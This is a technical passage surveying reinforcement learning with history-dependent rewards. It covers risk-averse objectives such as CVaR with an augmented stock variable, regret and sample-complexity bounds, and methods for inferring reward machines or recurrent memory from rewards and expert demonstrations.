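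Muni and colleagues do the same for CVaR. After each real step, their algorithm updates the value of the chosen action for every stock on the grid. Their environment has 20 cells and 4 actions, so with 5,000 stock values the table has about 400,000 entries. To guarantee convergence, however, the agent only has to keep trying each of the 80 combinations of cell and action. The amount of computation doesn't shrink, since each real step requires 5,000 updates.

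Imagined steps are valid only if the memory doesn't influence the environment. In Bäuerle and Ott's gambling example, the player can bet at most what she has. A 4-unit bet by a player with 5 units can't be used directly to imagine a step for a player with 2, who couldn't have made that bet. The agent must also see the events that change the memory, which the gold-mining robot can't do.

### How much data caution costs

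Regret measures how much an agent loses while it learns. For CVaR, the regret of a run is the best possible CVaR minus the CVaR of the policy the agent used. The table below gives the bounds that Wang and colleagues prove on the total regret over K runs, for S states and A actions. It leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as K grows.

| Result | Total regret | Main assumptions |
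|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm, in its hardest environment | At least √(SAK/τ) | τ below 1/2 |
| Their algorithm | At most √(SAK)/τ | Known reward distributions |
| Their algorithm, continuous returns | At most √(SAK/τ) | Also, the returns of every policy have a probability density above some fixed minimum |

The number of stock values doesn't appear in any of them. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent doesn't need to explore different stocks because it knows how the stock changes. In the simpler version of their algorithm, the bonus for rarely tried actions depends only on how often the agent has tried the action in that state, whatever the stock was.

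The number of runs needed depends on the risk level τ. Suppose there are 100 states and 4 actions, and the target is an average regret of 0.1 per run. Ignoring constants, an ordinary agent with τ = 1 needs about 40,000 runs. With τ = 0.1, an agent needs about 400,000 runs if returns are continuous and 4 million under the general bound. If the agent had to explore each of 501 stock values separately, all of these numbers would be 501 times as large.

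A choice between two slot machines shows why a risk-averse objective takes more data. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.96, and otherwise they pay nothing. For τ = 0.05, the first has a CVaR of 0, because the worst 5% of its payments are all zeros. The second has a CVaR of 0.2, because a fifth of its worst 5% are ones. A difference of one percentage point in the probability of a payment therefore changes the objective by 0.2, and the player has to see many rare failures to detect the difference in probability.

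Continuous returns are a strong assumption, which fails in the coin game and any other task with whole-number rewards, where the total can take only separate values. The proof needs the assumption because the algorithm has to locate the τ-quantile of the returns. If a fair coin gives a reward of 0 or 1, for example, the sample median is as likely to be 1 as 0 however many samples are taken. For slot machines, Wang and colleagues reach the better bound without the assumption, but leave open whether this is possible in general.

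Computation is a tighter limit than data here. The algorithm uses a finer grid when training is longer, to keep rounding errors small, and it plans again after every run. Its running time grows as S²AHK² for S states, A actions, H steps and K runs. With 50 steps and 400,000 runs, that is about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take about ten years at a billion per second.

The bounds above still grow with the number of states in the environment. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs*, remove this dependence by assuming that the transition probabilities have a simple hidden structure:

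p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s′)

Here φ and ψ are unknown lists of d numbers, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. The algorithm learns φ and ψ from data, plans on the state and the amount still missing, and finds a policy within ε of the best CVaR after about

H⁷A²d⁴ / (τ²ε²)

runs. There may be infinitely many states. The guarantee requires that the designer's set of candidate functions contains the true φ and ψ, and that a subroutine can always find the candidates that fit the data best. The size of this set adds only a logarithmic factor.

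With 10 steps, 4 actions, d = 5, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁵ runs. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the minimum is closer to HAd/(τε²), which is 200,000 in this example. The computation is also polynomial, but its bound contains H¹⁹ and d¹². Results like these show that the required data need not grow with the number of states or stock values, but they don't predict how much data a practical algorithm will need.

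Bourel, Jonsson, Maillard and Talebi analysed regret for reward machines in a 2023 paper, and *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) follows it up. As with CVaR, the possible saving comes from pooling data. A learner that treats the product MDP as an unfamiliar environment has to estimate transition probabilities for every combination of state, node and action. If it knows the machine, it can use the data from all nodes to estimate them only once per state and action.

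Even with pooling, adding memory can make learning slower. When the objective is long-run average reward, standard regret bounds also grow with the diameter, the average time an agent needs to get between the two states hardest to connect, and memory can increase this time. If the bell in the coffee task rang once in 1,000 steps, the robot would need 1,000 steps on average to get from "nobody waiting" to "somebody waiting", even if it could cross the room in five.

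### Rewards that arrive too late

Tables can't handle large environments, so practical agents use neural networks, and augmentation causes further difficulties for these. Bäuerle and Ott's agent gets its penalty for the shortfall only at the end of the run, so it has to work out which of perhaps thousands of actions caused the shortfall, and in an endless run it never gets the penalty.

A less obvious problem affects endless runs with discounting. With no rewards along the way, the value v of a state s and stock c only has to satisfy

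v(s, c) = max over actions of γ · E[v(s′, c′)]

A function that is 0 everywhere satisfies this equation, and Muni and colleagues prove that it is the only bounded solution. The true solution is unbounded because the shortfall grows without limit as the stock becomes more negative. Bäuerle and Ott prove uniqueness only among functions of a special shape, which a neural network's output doesn't have to have. An algorithm that starts with zeros, as many do, would stop at once and rate all policies equally.

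Muni and colleagues spread the penalty over the run. For a step with stock c and reward r, the agent receives

min(c + r, 0) − min(c, 0)

This reward is the negative of the change in the shortfall. The general formula of Ávila Pires and colleagues gives the same reward for f(x) = min(x, 0), so its discounted sum again ranks all policies correctly for a given initial stock.

Suppose γ = 0.5, the stock starts at 0 and the rewards are 1, −3 and 1. The first reward creates a surplus, so the agent receives 0, and the stock becomes 2. The −3 uses up the surplus and leaves a shortfall of 1, so the agent receives −1, and the stock becomes −2. The last reward reduces the shortfall by 1, so the agent receives 1. The discounted sum of what the agent receives is −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which equals the discounted return of the original rewards.

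With this reward, no value exceeds the largest possible return in magnitude, and value iteration converges to the right solution from any bounded starting point. The agent can also clip the stock to within the largest possible return of zero, because above that range no shortfall is possible and below it every reward counts in full.

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a 4 × 5 grid in which a robot had to reach a goal. Each step carried a penalty of 1, or 10 in a crater, and the robot moved in the intended direction only 75% of the time. They trained a Q-learning agent for 75,000 episodes with ten random seeds and tested each policy on 10,000 runs. One training run produced policies for all risk levels τ. For small τ, these policies had a better CVaR than the policy with the best expected return, and the robot entered fewer craters as τ fell. The results closely matched exact planning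 except for τ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes from a short corridor to a longer, safer path.

The experiment confirms that the algorithm is correct, but it doesn't measure how much faster the new reward makes learning, because it has no comparison with an agent that receives the penalty only at the end. Muni and colleagues also list the restriction to tables as a limitation.

The same idea helps less with other objectives. For the probability of finishing with a total of at least 0, the change in the objective is 1 when the total rises to 0 or more, −1 when it falls below 0 again, and 0 otherwise. If the total first reaches 0 at the last step, the agent still learns nothing until then.

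### Networks with an extra input

Nägele and colleagues provide some evidence that neural networks can use added memory. Their lunar lander and trading agents used a standard algorithm and took the memory as one or a few extra inputs. They recommend a fixed-size summary because a full reward history would lengthen the input at every step.

Even a small input can be hard for a network to use. Networks usually give similar answers for similar inputs, but the best action can change abruptly with the stock. In the coin game with a target total, the agent should play safe at a stock of −1 and gamble at −1.01. Discounting can also greatly change the stock's scale. With γ = 0.99, 500 steps without reward multiply it by about 150. The network also needs to train on stock values similar to those it will encounter, so Ávila Pires and colleagues had to relabel recorded Pong games with other stocks.

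An agent that relabels its experience still has to explore the environment. Suppose a task has ten stages, and an agent that acts at random completes each with probability 0.1, so it finishes all ten about once in ten billion attempts. If the event that completes the last stage can happen at any time, the agent can learn about it during the first stage by relabelling its experience as if the machine were already at the last node. But if the event happens only in a room that opens after the ninth stage, the agent has no experience of it to relabel until it reaches that room.

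### A test of scale

According to the theory, the amount of data an agent needs should hardly depend on the number of memory values. A direct test would use one large environment, such as a video game with images as input, and increase the memory from 10 values to 10,000. It should also switch relabelling and redistributed rewards on and off separately, and include a recurrent network that learns its own memory. Episodes would have to be much longer than the shortened Pong games.

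Testing the result also takes many runs. At τ = 0.01, 10,000 test runs contain only 100 from the tail, and a few unusually bad ones can noticeably change their average. If the data an agent needs still rises with the number of memory values despite relabelling, the network is failing to generalise across its added input, and more efficient exploration won't solve that.

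## Learning the missing memory from rewards and demonstrations

In every example so far, the designer supplied the agent's memory as a running total, a bit or the nodes of an automaton. Sometimes she can't, because she doesn't know the rules a program or person uses to assign rewards, or because she has only recordings of an expert at work. The agent then has to learn from data what to remember.

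### Conflicting rewards

Missing memory usually first shows up when the same step earns different rewards on different occasions, which Hyde and Santos (2024) call a reward conflict in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*. If rewards are deterministic, a single conflict proves that the state leaves out something relevant.

Random rewards cause conflicts too, and Gaon and Brafman point out that these are hard to tell apart from conflicts caused by missing memory. Hyde and Santos suggest comparing the rewards that follow different histories. Suppose half of all coffee deliveries earn 1 and the other half earn −1. Remembering a bell helps if 95 out of 100 deliveries after it earn 1, but not if those deliveries show the same even split. This comparison only works for features of the past that the learner checks, and there are very many possible features.

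In the coffee task, where rewards aren't random, six short runs are enough to find the memory:

| Events | Rewards | What the run shows |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −1 | In the first node, a delivery earns −1 |
| Bell, coffee, coffee | 0, 1, −1 | A bell leads to a second node, where a delivery earns 1 and leads back to the first |
| Bell, bell, coffee | 0, 0, 1 | Another bell changes nothing |
| Bell, nothing, coffee | 0, 0, 1 | Doing nothing in the second node changes nothing |
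| Nothing, coffee | 0, −1 | Doing nothing in the first node changes nothing |
| Coffee, coffee | −1, −1 | An unwelcome delivery changes nothing |

A delivery earns −1 in one of the first two runs and 1 in the other, so a machine with a single node can't fit both. With two nodes, 16 different sets of transitions fit these two runs. The other four runs rule out all but one, the machine with the nodes "nobody waiting" and "somebody waiting".

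### The smallest automaton that fits

Larger machines also fit the six runs, for example one that changes its rewards after the tenth bell. Most methods therefore look for the smallest machine that fits. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn its policy and its memory together:

1. The agent learns a policy with its current machine, which at first may have a single node.
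2. Whenever the rewards of a run contradict the machine, the algorithm stores that run.
3. The algorithm finds the smallest machine that fits all stored runs, and the agent continues with it.

Searching for the smallest machine is hard. With 2 nodes and 3 kinds of event there are only 64 possible sets of transitions, but with 10 nodes and 10 kinds of event there are 10¹⁰⁰. Deciding whether a machine with at most k nodes fits a given set of runs is NP-complete, which follows from a 1978 result by Mark Gold. For k = 1, then k = 2 and so on, Xu and colleagues write a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when such a machine exists, and give it to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a formula can be satisfied.

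Requiring the smallest machine also makes the method converge. Only finitely many machines are no larger than the true one, and exploration eventually rules out each wrong one. A learner that could add nodes freely might keep memorising individual runs forever.

The runs must be long enough for the contradictions to appear. For an office with 108 cells and a machine with four nodes, Xu and colleagues' theorem requires about 3 × 10³³ steps per run, although their own office runs had 1,000. But 1,728 steps are enough if each machine has at most four nodes. The shortest run that exposes a wrong machine never repeats a combination of cell, true node and learned node, because cutting out the steps between the repeats would leave a shorter run that also exposes it, and there are only 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 combinations.

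In their experiments, Xu and colleagues replaced the solver with a faster method called state merging. It starts from a tree in which every observed history has its own node, then merges pairs of nodes as long as the result fits all the runs. This gives up the guarantee of convergence, but the agents still learned optimal policies, within 100,000 steps in a driving task and 150,000 in an office task.

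Adding memory is not enough if it records the wrong information. A comparison agent had one bit per kind of event to record whether that event had happened yet, and it earned almost no reward in the driving task after two million steps. The car had to stop for exactly one time step at each junction on ordinary roads and never on priority roads, and a bit for "has stopped before" doesn't help with the next junction.

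### Learning without a list of events

Xu and colleagues' agent knows which events might matter, such as stopping at a junction. Hyde and Santos drop this assumption, so any combination of state, action and next state could be a trigger that changes the node. They write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables here are all 0 or 1. Each observed step has one variable for every pair of nodes it might connect, and the solver must satisfy four conditions:

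- every step connects exactly one pair of nodes;
- every step starts in the node where the previous one ended;
- the same step from the same node always leads to the same node;
- the same step from the same node always earns the same reward.

Among the solutions, the solver picks one with the fewest triggers. If there is none, the program adds a node and tries again.

The agents learned optimal policies in all four office tasks, but the computing time rose steeply:

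| Task | Runs stored | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 4 | 0.1 seconds |
| Deliver mail | 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| Deliver both | 39 | 4,200 seconds |
| Visit four rooms in order | 44 | 12,000 seconds |

Rewards along the way make the problem much easier, because each one is a clue to the current node. In a simulated kitchen, an agent had to cook, eat and leave. When it received a reward at each stage, the solver needed 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 1,103 seconds when it received the whole reward at the end. With dishwashing added and a single final reward, the solver had not found a stable solution after 100,000 seconds.

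To save time, Hyde and Santos assumed in all their experiments that a machine never returns to a node it has left. The coffee machine does return to an earlier node after every welcome delivery, so under this assumption it would need a new node whenever somebody starts or stops waiting. Ten requests would then take 21 nodes instead of two.

### Putting questions to the environment

A learner that can choose its experiments avoids the hardness of fitting a fixed set of runs. Gaon and Brafman use Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* to learn which histories earn a reward. The learner asks whether a particular history earns the reward and whether a proposed automaton is correct, and it needs only a polynomial number of these questions.

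The algorithm keeps one short history for each node it has found, along with a list of continuations to try. It assigns two histories to different nodes if some continuation gives different rewards after each. For example, "coffee" gives different rewards after "nothing" and after "bell". To find which node an event leads to, the algorithm adds the event to a stored history and checks which stored history the result matches.

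In reinforcement learning, no teacher answers the agent's questions, so the agent has to find the answers by acting. It checks whether a history earns a reward by trying to reproduce that history, and it tests its automaton by exploring until a run contradicts the automaton. Gaon and Brafman prove that this method converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

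Reproducing a history can take many attempts. In the grid world, a move goes in the intended direction 60% of the time, so a sequence of ten moves succeeds about once in 165 tries. The program stops after a fixed number of attempts and records "no reward", which can be false. The proof doesn't cover this shortcut.

L* did much better than state merging when the agent only had to choose between slot machines, where it can reproduce any history exactly. In the grid world, when the reward was for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains, state merging combined with the R-max learning algorithm came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, while L* failed. When the reward required two moves to the right just before picking, L* learned the best policy after about 10 million steps and state merging got stuck. Neither found the best policy when both rewards were available. Hyde and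 Santos mention that Rens and Raskin (2020) applied L* to reward machines.

### Memory that predicts observations

When part of the environment is hidden, an agent can look for a memory that makes its observations predictable. *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie et al., 2019) gives the example of a button that makes a cookie appear in a red or a blue room. If the agent presses the button and finds the red room empty, the cookie must be in the blue room. A machine with a node for this situation can predict that the blue room will not be empty.

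For every node and current observation, the method lists the observations that have come next in the data. A machine's score is the sum, over all steps in the data, of the logarithm of the length of the matching list, and lower is better. The search changes one transition at a time and keeps track of recent machines to avoid returning to them. If the agent later sees an observation that isn't on the list, it adds the run to its data and searches again.

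The agents could detect room colours and objects, and they took their first 200,000 steps at random. In three small worlds with hidden objects, the agents did far better than four standard deep learning methods, three of which used recurrent networks. None of the four made much progress even after five million steps.

However, this score can overlook memory that matters only for rewards. In the coffee task, the bell rings with probability 1/4 whatever happened before, so knowing that somebody is waiting doesn't help predict the next observation. A single-node machine therefore scores as well as the correct one. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that their score tests only a necessary condition for a good machine.

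### What demonstrations reveal

Recordings of an expert contain no rewards, so a learner has to infer the memory from the expert's choices. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, assume the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Such an expert sometimes takes each action but takes better ones more often, so in the long run the recordings cover every possible history.

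If the expert acts differently in the same state after two sequences of events, those sequences must lead to different nodes of the machine. A SAT solver finds the smallest machine that separates all such pairs, and a standard method then finds rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

Many machines can explain the same behaviour, so the best possible result is a machine that would produce the expert's policy in this environment. Shehab and colleagues prove that the method finds one if it knows the policy after all event sequences up to length

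|S| · u²

where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. The argument is the one that gave 1,728 steps for the office. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, the formula gives 256 events, but sequences of six were enough. The solver found six machines, which were the true one with its nodes renamed in every possible way.

Demonstrations don't reveal the difference between memory states in which the demonstrator acts the same way. In one task, a robot had to build arrangement a and then b from toy blocks without passing through d. Success earned a reward of 1 per step forever, while passing through d earned 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The robot's later actions didn't affect its reward in either case, so it acted at random after both success and failure. More than 1,000 reward machines with four nodes fitted the data, as did one with only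 three.

The ambiguity matters when conditions such as the discount factor change. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Shehab and colleagues use, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth the same as a single reward of 10, so both lead to the same behaviour. With a factor of 0.99, the endless reward is worth 100, while the single reward is still worth 10. A robot with the single reward might then prefer another task the expert would have turned down.

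The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the expert's exact probabilities. With 100 recordings of each history, two estimates of the same 50% probability typically differ by about seven percentage points, and a learner that treated every difference as real would give almost every history its own node. Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a finite set of recordings to future work. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends the approach to learners that also don't know which events matter.

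### Memory inside a neural network

A recurrent neural network can learn a memory without any explicit nodes. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) trains one on whole runs, each with a single overall score. At every step, the network updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, and predicts a reward. Training adjusts the network until the predicted rewards of each run add up to the run's score. The agent then receives the predicted rewards as its goal and the hidden state as its memory.

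In one of five test tasks, a treasure had value only if the agent had already collected a key. The average squared error of the predicted scores was 7.8 for a model without memory and 0.4 for the best recurrent design. In another task, the treasure's value changed from −1 to 1 halfway through the run, and adding memory cut the error from 131 to 0.6. Agents trained on the learned rewards did nearly as well as agents given the true rewards and the true hidden information, and in two tasks they did better. The recurrent models' hidden state had only two numbers, which the researchers knew in advance would be enough.

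A program produced all the scores. Human scores would add another problem, because the judges' biases can also depend on the past. Psychologists have found that people give extra weight to the best or worst moment of an experience and to its end. A network that predicts such scores perfectly has also learned this bias, and an agent trained on the network's predictions may neglect the middle of a task.

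*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* trains the memory directly for reward. It adjusts the policy and the rule that updates the agent's internal state together to raise the expected return. On a range of tasks where the past matters, this did better than memories trained to predict. This result is consistent with the coffee task, where remembering the bell improves the reward but not the predictions.

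Adjusting both the memory and the policy in small steps can get stuck. Suppose the agent's memory doesn't record the bell, and its policy doesn't use the memory but is otherwise the best possible without one. A small change to the memory has no effect because the policy doesn't use it, and a small change in how the policy uses the memory doesn't help because the memory contains nothing useful. The gradient is zero although a better agent exists, so random starting values are needed to avoid this point.

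### Noise and events that never happen

Methods that require a perfect fit fail when rewards are noisy. If one in ten welcome deliveries earns nothing by accident, the run "bell, coffee" sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. No automaton of any size can fit both results, so a search that adds nodes until it finds a perfect fit would never stop.

*Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (Christoffersen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that tolerates noise and favours small automata. In one test, an agent had to visit two opposite corners of a grid in the right order. The environment withheld the reward in 10% of successful runs and randomised 10% of moves. The agent still learned a good policy in fewer steps than a recurrent network did.

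They also found that an automaton can predict the reward incorrectly and still contain the memory the agent needs. In a corridor, the agent had to touch the right end and then the left end. One learned automaton signalled success at the fourth square from the left instead of at the left end. It still recorded whether the agent had touched the right end, which is all the agent needs to choose its direction.

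Too little data leads to the opposite error, a memory that is too small. A robot that must deliver both coffee and mail can be in four situations: carrying nothing, only coffee, only mail or both. Hyde and Santos's program used an average of only 3.2 nodes for this task, because some agents settled on one order and hardly ever tried the other. The agents still performed optimally in the original office. But if somebody moved the mail room so that fetching mail first became quicker, a machine without a node for "only mail" could mislead the robot.

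Searching for the smallest machine makes this error more likely, because the search removes any distinction not needed to fit the data. Suppose somebody cancels an order in one run out of 10,000, and delivering the coffee anyway is a serious mistake. A learner that sees 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of never seeing a cancellation. It would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Ordinary exploration doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can try every action in every state without trying every history. As in the task with ten stages, an agent that explores at random rarely completes a particular long sequence. Gaon and Brafman observed that once their agents had found one reward, they kept repeating the same path and had trouble finding others.

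### Testing a learned memory

A good fit to the original runs is weak evidence that the learned memory is correct, because the search selects for that fit. New histories give better evidence, especially histories that the learner treats as equivalent but has never compared.

If a designer knows the maximum size of the true machine, she can check a learned machine with a finite number of tests. Suppose she has learned the two-node coffee machine and knows that the true one has at most three nodes. If the two machines ever give different rewards, they do so on some sequence of at most 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 events. There are three kinds of event, so she has 81 sequences of four to check. The rarest is four bells in a row, which happens by chance once in 256 runs on average. Without a limit on the number of nodes, no finite test is enough, because the reward could change after more deliveries than the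 test includes.

A neural network's memory has no nodes to count, so the designer has to choose histories that reveal what the memory tracks. Early and colleagues did this for a task in which an agent charges up before entering a treasure zone. They wrote four runs by hand, in which the agent charged too briefly, too long, for the right time, or kept moving in and out of the charger. The network's hidden state followed the true charge level. They also swapped the scores of randomly chosen runs. On almost every measure, at least 30% of the scores had to be swapped before the best recurrent model was as inaccurate as the memoryless model with correct scores.

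The designer should also test the agent in an altered environment where previously rare histories are common. If people supply the scores, she can show them new runs where the scores predicted by models with and without memory differ most, and see which model predicts their judgements better.
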